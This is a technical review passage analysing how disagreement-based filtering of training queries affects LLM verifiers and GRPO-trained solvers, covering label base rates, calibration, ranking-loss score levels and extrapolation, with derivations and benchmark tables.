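These rules all select for some kind of intermediate or high difficulty, but one rule can keep a query that all the others drop. For example, if the solver always gets a problem wrong and the verifier always accepts a particular wrong solution to it, only the rule that Nie and colleagues use would keep that problem and solution.

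### How well the verifiers select

Montgomery and colleagues tested their verifier on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter solver. Besides best-of-N and a weighted vote, they tried pessimistic verification, which takes the average score of the solutions that reach a given answer and subtracts a penalty of 0.5 · ln(N)/(n + 1), where N is the number of samples and n is the number that reach that answer. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and an answer that appears 15 times loses 0.11, so a rare answer needs a much higher average score to win. The shorter version of the work uses a 7-billion-parameter verifier and a penalty that falls more slowly with n.

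The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with 32 samples. GPQA consists of science questions, and the others are mathematics.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Plain vote, no verifier | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N, 1.5B verifier | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
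| Best-of-N, 7B verifier | 79.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Pessimistic, 1.5B verifier | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Pessimistic, 7B verifier | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 66.2 |

Both verifiers have learned something, since best-of-N beats a single solution on every test set. But used alone, both score about four to six points below a plain vote on the two AIME sets. Combined with the vote, they add 0.8 to 3.6 points to it. The AIME gains are small, because each set has 30 problems and 2.5 points is less than one problem. The published confidence intervals, about half a point either way, come from resampling solutions to the same problems, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems.

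Zhang and colleagues report a much larger improvement, 25.2 percentage points over an existing verifier. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with 128 candidate solutions each, their verifier reached 79.0% and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a discriminative model, reached 53.8%. A more useful baseline is Qwen3-4B, the model they started from. It reached 72.4% without training when prompted to verify solutions, so their whole method added 6.6 points.

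With 128 candidates, the method improved on untrained Qwen3-4B on the other sets. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 57.4% on Gaokao2023, a Chinese university entrance exam, and from 36.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2024, or from 11 problems to 16. On GSM8K it rose from 92.2% to 93.3%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier that scores individual steps, reached 95.4%.

This comparison has two gaps. First, it doesn't include a plain vote, the baseline that beat best-of-N on both AIME sets in Montgomery and colleagues' experiments. Second, the same solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote both the training and test solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that error detection depends heavily on which solver wrote the solution, so a verifier trained on this solver's mistakes has an advantage over the rival verifiers that it might not keep with another solver.

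Zhang and colleagues tested how well their verifier judged solutions from a different solver, Qwen3-8B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its verdicts were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for untrained Qwen3-4B. On 150 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, the figures were 66.0% and 40.0%. Their verifier could run code on the programming tasks and search the web on the factual ones, so the tools may account for much of the gain.

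Nie and colleagues instead measure the share of invalid proofs that the system rejects while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. In their baseline, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judges the whole proof 16 times and the votes are counted.

| Benchmark | Invalid proofs | Vote on whole proof | Proposer and untrained validator | Proposer and trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
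| Hard2Verify | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Splitting the work between proposer and validator helped on all three benchmarks. After training, the validator caught about 11 more invalid proofs on Putnam100, two or three more on the research-level problems in FirstProof-Eval, and two or three fewer on Hard2Verify. Over 60% of the training examples came from earlier Putnam competitions, so the largest gain was on the material most familiar from training. Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection thresholds for this table using the test proofs themselves, which inflates the results of every method in it.

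### What the filter itself contributed

None of these works tests the effect of the filter on its own. Montgomery and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. One varied the size of the pessimistic penalty. The other gave the verifier the solver's preliminary reasoning as well as its final write-up, which lowered accuracy. For both, they had again removed the uniform groups from the validation data. Zhang and colleagues varied the direction in which the verifier checks a solution, its access to Python, its size, the number of checks per solution and the stages of training. *Turing LLM Post-Training* includes ablations of how the team merges several specialist models into one, but not of its pass-rate rule.

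The comparison of training stages comes closest to testing the filter, because it covers the steps that use filtered data. Zhang and colleagues report that their checking procedure gained up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023 without any training, that supervised fine-tuning added more, and that reinforcement learning added more again. This is evidence that training on filtered data works, but not that the same amount of unfiltered data would have worked less well. The size of the training effect is also a little uncertain, because a table of supposedly untrained verifiers lists exactly the same scores for the 4-billion-parameter model as the main results table lists for the trained one. One of the tables is presumably mislabelled.

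For some of the training stages, most of the filter's effect can be worked out from the loss function without an experiment. Under the ranking loss of Montgomery and colleagues, the uniform groups would have contributed only a weak pull towards zero. The team trained on 11,420 groups in batches of 32, which takes 357 updates. Without the filter, one pass through the data would have taken about 1,000 updates, with only 12 informative groups in a typical batch. The filter cut the number of updates by nearly two-thirds, and there is little reason to expect that it made the verifier much better or worse at ranking.

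Much the same is true of dropping groups with identical rewards during GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' objective, such groups would contribute only a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and keeping them in the batch would reduce the weight of the other groups. Dropping them mainly affects the size of the updates and how much compute training takes.

It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues' question filter helped. The filter removes examples that both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO could have used. The discarded groups probably include many easy, repetitive solutions as well as errors that the solver makes consistently, so removing them could help or hurt.

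A fair test of the filter would be to train one verifier on the filtered problems and another on an equally large random sample of all the problems, with the same number of updates, and then test both on unfiltered problems. Training the second verifier on all the problems instead would confuse the effect of the filter with the effect of having less data, since the filter can remove nearly two-thirds of them.

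Nie and colleagues ran one controlled experiment on selecting verifier data, although it concerns labels, not disagreement. Some of the errors that the proposer lists for an invalid proof are imaginary or trivial, so a validator with access to the reference solution votes five times on each one, and the researchers keep it as a substantial error only if at least three votes agree. Without this audit, the trained validator's rejection rate at the 5% limit fell from 89.6% to 84.8% on Putnam100, from 83.2% to 82.6% on Hard2Verify and from 62.3% to 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval. These drops amount to about three invalid proofs on Putnam100 and about one on each of the others, so the evidence is weak, although the rate fell on all three. The audit matters more for a rule that keeps the examples a validator always gets wrong, because a wrong label will also make a correct validator appear wrong every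 time.

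## What does the filter do to the mix of queries and labels?

The mixed-correctness filter's effect on a training set depends only on the group size k and each query's pass rate p, the probability that a sampled solution is correct.

### Which queries survive

With independent solutions, a group is uniform with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that Bay and Yearick give, so the filter keeps the query with probability

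S = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that S is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ, and falls steadily on both sides. With eight solutions, a query survives the filter 99.2% of the time at p = 0.5, 83.2% at p = 0.2 and 33.7% at p = 0.05. The formula is symmetric about p = 1/2, so a query at p = 0.95 also survives 33.7% of the time.

The formula applies to a single query, and using a pool's average pass rate in it gives a badly wrong answer. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight solutions to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver. About 26% of the solutions were correct. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.26, about 9% of the groups would be uniform, but 65% were.

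Most of that gap probably arises because most problems are either easy or hard for the solver. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the pass rates of a model with mean accuracy m roughly follow a Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution, a U-shaped curve with most questions near 0 or 1. Averaging the formula over that curve for m = 0.26 gives a prediction that 53% of groups are uniform. The rest of the gap could come from a pool with more very easy and very hard problems than the curve predicts, or from grading software that makes the same mistake on every solution in a group. Xin does not separate these causes.

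When a group's solutions come from several solvers, as in the work of Montgomery and colleagues, the terms pᵏ and (1 − p)ᵏ become products of the individual solvers' success and failure rates. Each product is at most the corresponding power of the average rate, so a query is at least as likely to survive the filter as it would be with a single solver that has the same average success rate.

### What happens to the labels

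The filter also changes the share of correct solutions within a query. Before filtering, that share averages p. The all-correct groups contribute pᵏ to this average and the all-wrong groups contribute nothing, so removing both leaves p − pᵏ, spread over the groups that survive:

expected share correct = (p − pᵏ) / (1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ).

The filter keeps a correct solution only if at least one of the other k − 1 solutions is wrong, which has probability 1 − pᵏ⁻¹. It keeps an incorrect solution only if at least one of the others is correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At p = 0.95 and k = 8, these probabilities are 30% and practically 100%, so the filter discards 70% of the correct solutions and keeps almost all the incorrect ones.

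| Group size k | Chance that a query with p = 0.95 survives | Share correct in its surviving groups | Pass rates that survive more often than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 50.0% | none |
| 4 | 18.5% | 73.0% | 16% to 84% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 85.1% | 8% to 92% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 91.1% | 4% to 96% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 1% to 99% |

With two solutions per query, a group that survives the filter must have one right and one wrong, so every query looks 50% correct, whether its true pass rate p is 0.95 or 0.05. With k solutions, at least one must be wrong, which caps the share correct at (k − 1)/k. For k = 8 the cap is 87.5%, and very easy queries all end up close to it. On average, a query with p = 0.95 appears 85.1% correct and one with p = 0.99 appears 87.1% correct, although the first has five times the error rate of the second.

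Stricter rules distort the labels more. The rule in *Turing LLM Post-Training* requires at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. With eight samples, a query at p = 0.95 would pass only 5.7% of the time, and on average 73.7% of the solutions in the passing groups would be correct. A rule that treats correct and incorrect solutions differently distorts the labels even at p = 0.5. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a query only if the solver gets at least one solution right and at least half of them wrong, which worked better than only removing the uniform groups. Under this rule, groups of eight from a query at p = 0.5 would be 39.5% correct on average. Both rules select queries for training a solver, so these figures show what would happen if a developer applied the same rules to a verifier's labelled solutions.

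### A worked pool

Suppose a pool has 10,000 queries with eight solutions each. Half the queries have a pass rate of 0.95, 20% have 0.5 and 30% have 0.05. The mixed-correctness filter keeps about 4,677 queries, or 46.8% of the pool.

| Pass rate | Share of queries before | Share of queries after | Solutions correct before | Solutions correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 36.0% | 95% | 85.1% |
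| 0.5 | 20% | 42.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 21.6% | 5% | 14.9% |
| Whole pool | 100% | 100% | 59% | 55.1% |

The filter moves the overall base rate only from 59% to 55%, so a developer who checked only that number could miss larger changes in the mix. The middle group more than doubles its share of the queries. Among the easy queries, the filter keeps essentially all of the 2,000 incorrect solutions but only about 11,500 of the 38,000 correct ones, so mistakes become three times as common. The hard queries shift by the same amount in the other direction, and the two shifts largely cancel in the total. In a pool split evenly between pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05, they would cancel exactly, and the base rate would stay at 50% despite the same distortion inside every query.

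The table combines two effects. The mix of queries changes because some queries survive the filter more often than others. The labels within a query change only because the developer filters and trains on the same samples. If the developer used the eight solutions only to choose queries and then sampled new ones for training, the easy queries would still make up 36.0% of the set, but 95% of their solutions would again be correct, and the overall base rate would be 56.5%. The changed mix of queries therefore accounts for about two and a half points of the nearly four-point fall in the base rate, and the changed labels account for the rest.

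*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of solver training, makes a similar distinction between selecting queries and selecting completed solutions. Keeping each query x with a probability proportional to a weight w(x) changes the query distribution from d(x) to one proportional to w(x)d(x), so the solver trains towards a different objective unless developers correct for the weights. Selecting completed solutions by their rewards leaves a set that no longer represents what the solver writes. The mixed-correctness filter does both when a verifier learns from the same samples that decided which queries to keep. The weight w(x) is then the survival probability S.

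### Filtering without an answer key

If the solver gives final answer a with probability qₐ, a query survives the answer-disagreement filter with probability

1 − Σ qₐᵏ,

where the sum runs over all the answers, right and wrong. With one right answer, the expected share correct in a surviving group is p − pᵏ divided by this probability. The filter keeps every all-wrong group that contains at least two different wrong answers, so its effect on hard queries depends on how the solver's errors are spread.

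For a query with p = 0.05 and k = 8, all the solutions are wrong in 66% of groups. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, the filter drops all of those groups. As with an answer key, 33.7% of groups then survive, and 14.9% of their solutions are correct. If the errors are spread evenly over 19 wrong answers, the filter keeps nearly all groups, and the share of correct solutions stays at 5%.

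Most easy queries (p = 0.95) still drop out however their wrong answers are distributed, because all eight sampled solutions give the right answer. In the pool above, if every wrong answer has a probability of 0.05, the answer-disagreement filter keeps 67% of the queries. The share of hard queries rises from 30% to 45%, and the base rate drops from 59% to 39%. If each query had only one possible wrong answer, the base rate would be 55%, as with the mixed-correctness filter, so two pools with identical pass rates can give very different training sets.

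### The same selection in solver training

The most detailed analysis of mixed groups concerns solvers trained with GRPO and its relatives. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, start from the advantage of a solution, its reward r minus the group's share of correct solutions p̂. Ideally the algorithm would subtract the true pass rate p instead. The error is therefore p − p̂, the same for every solution in the group. Their main theorem is that, among mixed groups, this error is negative on average for p < 1/2, zero for p = 1/2 and positive for p > 1/2. Its exact average is

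p(1 − p)[pᵏ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹] / (1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ).

This is the pass rate minus the expected share correct derived above. At k = 8, it is +0.099 for p = 0.95 and −0.099 for p = 0.05. When p is below 1/k, the error is negative in every mixed group, because each has at least one correct solution and so p̂ ≥ 1/k.

Yang and colleagues also work out how the error depends on the group size, k. Close to p = 1/2, the error is about (k − 1)/(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1) times the distance from 1/2, a factor of 0.43 for groups of four and 0.055 for groups of eight. At any fixed pass rate it shrinks exponentially as k grows, but for queries with a pass rate around 1/k it shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. Larger groups therefore shift the problem to queries with more extreme pass rates without removing it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't remove it either.

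Over all groups, including the uniform ones, p̂ averages p. Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is biased only after selection. For a solver, this weakens the result considerably. Uniform groups add nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, so dropping them and refilling the batch raises every query's expected contribution by the same factor and leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. This does not hold for a verifier trained with cross-entropy, because it would have learned from the uniform groups.

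Yang and colleagues also conclude that correct solutions to hard queries get too little credit. At p = 0.05 and k = 8, the average credit is 0.83 instead of 0.95. This shortfall comes from including a solution's own reward in the group mean, not from selection. Including it shrinks every advantage to 7/8 of its proper size on average, even when no group is dropped. Selection does inflate the penalty for incorrect solutions to hard queries, which averages 0.145 instead of 0.05.

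Their remedy multiplies each advantage by a weight. The algorithm keeps a running estimate C of the solver's overall accuracy, updated after every batch. The weight is λ · exp(±|p̂ − C|), where λ is a constant and p̂ is the group's accuracy. The sign is positive for correct solutions in groups with accuracy below C and for incorrect solutions in groups with accuracy above C, and negative otherwise. Suppose C is 0.5, λ is 1.3 and a group has one correct solution out of eight. The correct solution gets a weight of 1.89 and the seven incorrect ones get 0.89. Groups whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect still contribute nothing.

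The reweighting improved three models under each of three training algorithms. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two programming benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, the reweighting raised the mathematics average from 46.5% to 48.7%, while doubling the group size to 16 without reweighting gave only 47.0%. Over five runs, the gain was statistically significant on each mathematics benchmark. With the same token budget for both methods, the reweighted run reached 48.0%.

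These gains are good evidence that the weights help, but weaker evidence that they help by removing the bias. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1%. Setting λ to 1 gave 47.4%, so more than half of the improvement depended on a constant that scales all advantages equally. The weights might instead help because giving more weight to rare successes on hard queries is a good way to train a solver.

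Yang and colleagues also checked for the bias directly. They took 50 queries from each of two data sets, all with exactly one correct solution out of eight, and sampled 128 solutions to each. In the larger sample, the pass rate was below 1/8 for 24 of the queries from one set and 15 from the other, so in most cases 1/8 was not an overestimate. This gives the theorem little empirical support, but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem averages over the possible groups of solutions to a single query, while the check looks at many queries with the same result.

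### How the retained set moves

A query's pass rate depends on the solver, so the set of surviving queries changes when the solver does. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, compare a query whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 during training with one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92. With eight solutions, the harder query's chance of surviving the filter rises from 34% to 83%, while the easier query's chance falls from 99% to 49%.

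The Beta curve gives a rough estimate of the filter's effect on a whole pool. At a mean accuracy of 26%, 47% of groups of eight are mixed, and 42% of the solutions in them are correct. At 50% accuracy, 61% of groups are mixed, and half of their solutions are correct. At 90% accuracy, only 23% are mixed, and 63% of their solutions are correct. The share of correct solutions in the retained set rises by 21 points while the solver's accuracy rises by 64. Mixed groups at 90% accuracy may be even rarer in practice, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that better models have more polarised pass rates.

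The share of mixed groups rose with solver size in one study and fell in another, as expected if the effect of size depends on how hard the pool is. In training runs on 17,398 mathematics problems, Ellison and colleagues found that 45.8% of groups were mixed for a 1.7-billion-parameter solver and 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Xin found that the share fell from 35% for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter one, although the larger solver's run was incomplete.

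When a pool covers several subjects, the filter also changes their proportions. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, point out that a task's share of the retained groups is proportional to its share of the input times the fraction of its groups that are mixed. Its share of the retained groups can therefore rise and then fall as the solver improves, even if the input never changes. They could not reconstruct the mix they had trained their own solver on, because their logs did not record which groups were discarded.

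When developers filter only once, before training, the selection reflects what the solver could do at that time. Solver training often repeats the filter, so a query dropped early can return later. *ReNCE* does this for most queries but permanently removes those with a measured pass rate above 0.8. Gholipour and colleagues warn that permanent removal hides any later decline in the solver's performance on those queries.

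Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a solver uses, affects which queries the filter keeps, even when the solver stays the same. For example, a solver might choose between a right and a wrong answer in one step, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the pass rate to 99.7%, so only 2.2% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. Doubling it lowers the pass rate to 81.3%, and 80.8% of groups are mixed. Real solutions involve hundreds of such choices, so the effect is less regular, but a query that the filter usually keeps at one temperature can easily be dropped at another. The labels also depend on the temperature, and a verifier trained on solutions sampled at temperature 1 may later have to judge solutions sampled at a lower one.

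## Why can filtering make a verifier's probabilities wrong?

A verifier's probabilities can be wrong for three reasons. Filtering changes how often solutions are correct in the training data. It also removes some kinds of query altogether, so the verifier has to extrapolate to them. Finally, a ranking loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, with or without a filter. Which of these reasons matter depends on how developers train the verifier.

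| Training method | Changed base rate | Undetermined level | Missing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared error on labels | Shifts the probabilities | No problem, since the labels fix the level | Affected |
| Ranking loss within each query | No effect | Affected, even without a filter | Affected |
| Reward for correct verdicts | Shifts how much evidence the verifier needs before it accepts | The probability of "True" drifts towards 0 or 1, even without a filter | Affected |

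The entries follow from the training objectives. They are not measurements.

### A changed base rate

Suppose half the solutions in a verifier's training set were correct, and the verifier scores a new solution 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the evidence from the solution multiplies the odds by 4. If 90% of the solutions the verifier scores in use are correct, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the same evidence raises them to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. If only 20% are correct, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the evidence makes them even, a probability of 50%. The score of 0.8 is therefore much too low in the first case and much too high in the second.

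Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general correction from Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate in training and b′ the base rate in use, a score s should become s′, where

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Saerens and colleagues tested how much ignoring the correction lowers accuracy, using small neural networks on an artificial data set with two classes. They trained the networks on equal numbers of each class and tested them on other mixes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, correcting for the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it made up 40%, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 90.6%. They measured accuracy, which is less sensitive to wrong probabilities than calibration is, because a wrong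 probability lowers accuracy only if it falls on the wrong side of one half.

The correction assumes that correct solutions look the same in training as they do in use, and that incorrect solutions do too. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds if developers choose training examples by their labels alone. Elkan warns about deleting examples by a rule that is correlated with their other properties.

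A disagreement filter is such a rule. In the previous section's example pool, easy queries (pass rate 0.95) supply 81% of correct solutions before filtering and 56% after. The typical correct solution in the filtered set therefore answers a harder query than the typical correct solution in the full pool.

Within a single query, though, the assumption does hold. If the solver samples its solutions independently, the chance that the filter keeps a solution to a given query depends only on whether the solution is correct. From the two survival chances derived in the previous section, filtering multiplies the odds of correctness for a query with pass rate p by

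(1 − pᵏ⁻¹) / (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹).

With groups of eight, this factor is 0.30 at p = 0.95, exactly 1 at p = 0.5, and 3.3 at p = 0.05. If a verifier recognises how hard a query is and fits the filtered labels perfectly, its odds will be off by that factor.

The error is largest when the evidence in the solution conflicts with the difficulty of the query. Suppose a solution to an easy query contains something suspicious, making the evidence 10 to 1 against it. The true probability that it is correct is 66%, because the solver nearly always gets this query right, but the verifier learns from the filtered data to output 36%. For a hard query (p = 0.05) and a solution with evidence of 10 to 1 in its favour, the true probability is 34% and the verifier outputs 64%. An operator who accepted every solution scored above 50% would reject the first, which is probably correct, and accept the second, which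 is probably wrong.

Correcting for the base rate of the whole pool doesn't help much. Filtering lowered that rate from 59% to 55%, so the correction multiplies all odds by 1.17. This raises the easy query's probability from 36% to 40%, which is still far too low, and the hard query's from 64% to 67%, which is further from the truth.

If the verifier cannot distinguish easy queries from hard ones, and the evidence is equally informative for both, the single correction is the right one. With the mixed-correctness filter, the correction would be small, as a score of 0.8 should have been 0.82. The answer-disagreement filter can require a larger correction. In the version of the pool where it lowered the base rate to 39%, a score of 0.8 should have been 0.90. Real verifiers can presumably estimate roughly how hard a query is, and the better they do this, the less a single correction helps.

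None of this affects a verifier trained with a ranking loss, because averaging over the pairs removes the effect of the share of correct solutions in the group.

### Rewards for correct verdicts

The verifier that Zhang and colleagues train, whose score is its probability of answering "True", earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose that, given everything the verifier has worked out, a solution is correct with probability s, and the verifier answers "True" with probability t. Its expected reward is

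t(2s − 1) + (1 − t)(1 − 2s) = (2t − 1)(2s − 1).

The reward is highest at t = 1 if s is above one half, whether s is 0.55 or 0.99, and at t = 0 if s is below one half. It therefore pushes t, the probability of "True", towards 0 or 1 rather than towards s. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, such as Zhang and colleagues use, keeps t from reaching 0 or 1 but doesn't make it equal to s. Training on unfiltered data would have the same problem.

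The filter changes how much evidence the verifier needs to accept a solution. Elkan notes that a classifier trained to maximise accuracy implicitly uses a threshold of one half. On a balanced training set, a solution reaches that threshold as soon as the evidence favours correctness even slightly. But if only 20% of solutions are correct, the verifier should accept one only when the evidence favours correctness by more than 4 to 1, and if 90% are correct, it should accept unless the evidence against the solution is stronger than 9 to 1.

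A verifier trained on balanced data accepts solutions too readily on hard queries and rejects them too readily on easy ones. For example, a verifier might accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, 97% of those it accepts are correct. If 20% are correct, only half of those it accepts are correct, so a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts would end up with a wrong answer half the time.

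### An undetermined score level

Any part of the score that depends only on the query cancels in a ranking loss, so adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all solutions to query x leaves the loss unchanged. A verifier that scores the correct solution 3 and the incorrect one 1 has the same loss as one that scores them −5 and −7. A sigmoid turns the first pair of scores into probabilities of 95% and 73%, and the second into 0.7% and 0.1%.

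If exactly one of two solutions to a query is correct, the difference between their scores gives the model's estimate of the probability that solution 1 is correct, σ(r₁ − r₂). This probability can be perfectly calibrated even if the verifier can't estimate how often either solution is correct.

Statisticians have used the same construction for decades under the name of conditional logistic regression. An epidemiologist might match each patient with a healthy person of the same age, or an economist might follow the same people over several years. Each group, called a stratum, gets its own intercept a, which stands for everything its members have in common. In the terms of this topic, the stratum is a query and the odds that solution i is correct are exp(a + hᵢ), where hᵢ depends on the solution. If exactly one of two solutions is correct, the probability that it is solution 1 is

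exp(a + h₁) / [exp(a + h₁) + exp(a + h₂)] = σ(h₁ − h₂).

The intercept cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula. For groups of two, conditional logistic regression matches the usual ranking loss for verifiers exactly. In larger groups, conditional logistic regression sums over every way of distributing the observed number of correct labels, while the ranking loss averages over pairs, but the intercept cancels in both.

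The parallel extends to the filter, because a stratum where every outcome is the same has no influence on the fit. There is only one way to distribute its labels, so that arrangement has probability 1 given the total, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The manual for Stata's *clogit*, a command that fits these models, gives an example using data on union membership among American women. Of 4,434 women, 2,481 never belonged to a union in the years covered and 263 always did. The command drops all 2,744 of them, which leaves 12,035 of the 26,200 observations. The manual calls the dropped records "perfectly valid observations in every sense", but they cannot affect this kind of estimate.

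From the remaining women, the model estimates that living in the South roughly halves the odds of belonging to a union. It cannot estimate the effect of race, which never changes within one woman's records, and it doesn't estimate how likely a particular woman is to be a member. Users can get a probability from Stata's *clogit postestimation* tools, but only by assuming that the woman's intercept is zero. Williams (2022), in *Panel Data and Multilevel Models for Categorical Outcomes*, warns that this assumption may be unreasonable. Anyone who reads the sigmoid of a ranking-trained verifier's score as a probability likewise assumes that every query's intercept is zero.

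There is a good reason to accept this limitation. Williams explains that the method controls for all stable differences between people, including unmeasured ones, but can't estimate their effects. Similarly, a verifier can't reduce a ranking loss by guessing which queries are easy, but the loss doesn't determine the absolute level of the verifier's scores.

A penalty on the size of the scores sets their level but doesn't make that level correct. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed a common level to take the median score of several reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. They added a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², which is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite. If the gap between the scores is 2, they become 1 and −1, and a sigmoid turns them into 73% and 27%. This happens whether the solver gets the query right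 95% of the time or 5%. Any shared convention works for taking a median, but using this one for probabilities amounts to assuming that the solver gets every query right half the time.

The penalty that Montgomery and colleagues use has a similar effect. Suppose training runs long enough for the penalty to set the overall level of the scores, and correct solutions score 4 points higher than incorrect ones. After a sigmoid converts the scores to probabilities, the average is 54% instead of 90% in a group with nine correct solutions out of ten, and 46% instead of 10% in a group with one.

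This depends on comparing solutions only within a query. Montgomery and colleagues write their loss over a "batch" of responses, and if a batch mixed solutions to different problems, c(x) would no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to a single prompt, so comparing solutions across queries could be one way to correct the probabilities.

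Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide the closest test of how arbitrary the level is in practice, although their paper, *Poolwise*, studied reward models for helpfulness and not verifiers of correctness. They fine-tuned small language models on 5,239 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. One version of the loss included each prompt's mean rating, and another left it out so that only differences between responses to the same prompt counted. Each model then picked the best 30% of all the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

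At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the means was slightly better at ranking two responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it picked across prompts had a mean rating 0.118 points lower. Their mean rating was lower in all five pairs of training runs. The gap is modest on a five-step scale, but it is consistent with the algebra, which predicts that removing information about the level does some harm to comparisons across prompts but none to those within a prompt.

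The same work also contains evidence that the level carries some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six published reward models and subtracted from each score the model's mean score on other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The mean rating of the responses selected across prompts fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. If the levels were arbitrary, removing them should have improved the selection or left it about the same. The largest fall was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which its developers had trained on pairwise preferences.

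A likely explanation is that the features that separate good from bad responses to the same prompt are also more common in responses to some prompts than others. A verifier that has learned to mark down arithmetic slips will give low scores to a whole group of solutions if they all contain slips, even though the ranking loss doesn't require this.

The level of a reward model's scores can be useful without being calibrated. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a cut-off for each model that kept 30% of the responses on half of the prompts. The cut-offs kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% for five of the six models on a second data set of the same kind. Some of that increase may be justified, since the responses in the second data set came from different models. Three of the six reward models were also trained on ratings rather than pairs. Even so, an operator who had promised to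 pass on 30% of responses would have passed on far more with those five models.

Filtering does no harm when the verifier is trained with a ranking loss, because queries whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect add nothing to that loss. But those queries hold much of the information about how often solutions are correct overall, so a developer who discards them and later wants probabilities will lack some of the most useful data for estimating them.

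### Queries missing from training

With groups of eight solutions, the mixed-correctness filter keeps a query with a pass rate of 0.999 0.8% of the time, and never keeps a query that the solver always fails. Every group it keeps has between one and seven correct solutions. A verifier trained on these groups therefore has no data on what probability to assign when practically all solutions are correct or all are wrong.

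Suppose a verifier correctly classifies a query as far too hard for the solver, but then assumes the lowest share of correct solutions that any of its training queries had, one in eight. If the evidence favours a fluent but wrong solution by 4 to 1, the verifier will give that solution a 36% probability of being correct. For a solver that never succeeds on the query, the right probability is zero. Another verifier might extrapolate the trend among the retained queries and give 2%. The two verifiers could have identical training losses, because the training set contains no query on which they differ.

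Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of divergence in reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times on the same data. The 25 models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when used to select the best of 16 new outputs for summarisation or dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds selected different outputs more than half the time. They disagreed even more about outputs from a language model that had been optimised against one of them.

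They tested a shift in the responses, whereas a disagreement filter shifts the queries, and their largest models had 3 billion parameters. The experiment shows that models that perform equally well on familiar data can differ greatly on other data, but it does not estimate how large the differences would be for a filtered verifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the same point more generally: comparisons do not fully determine a reward model outside the range its data covers.

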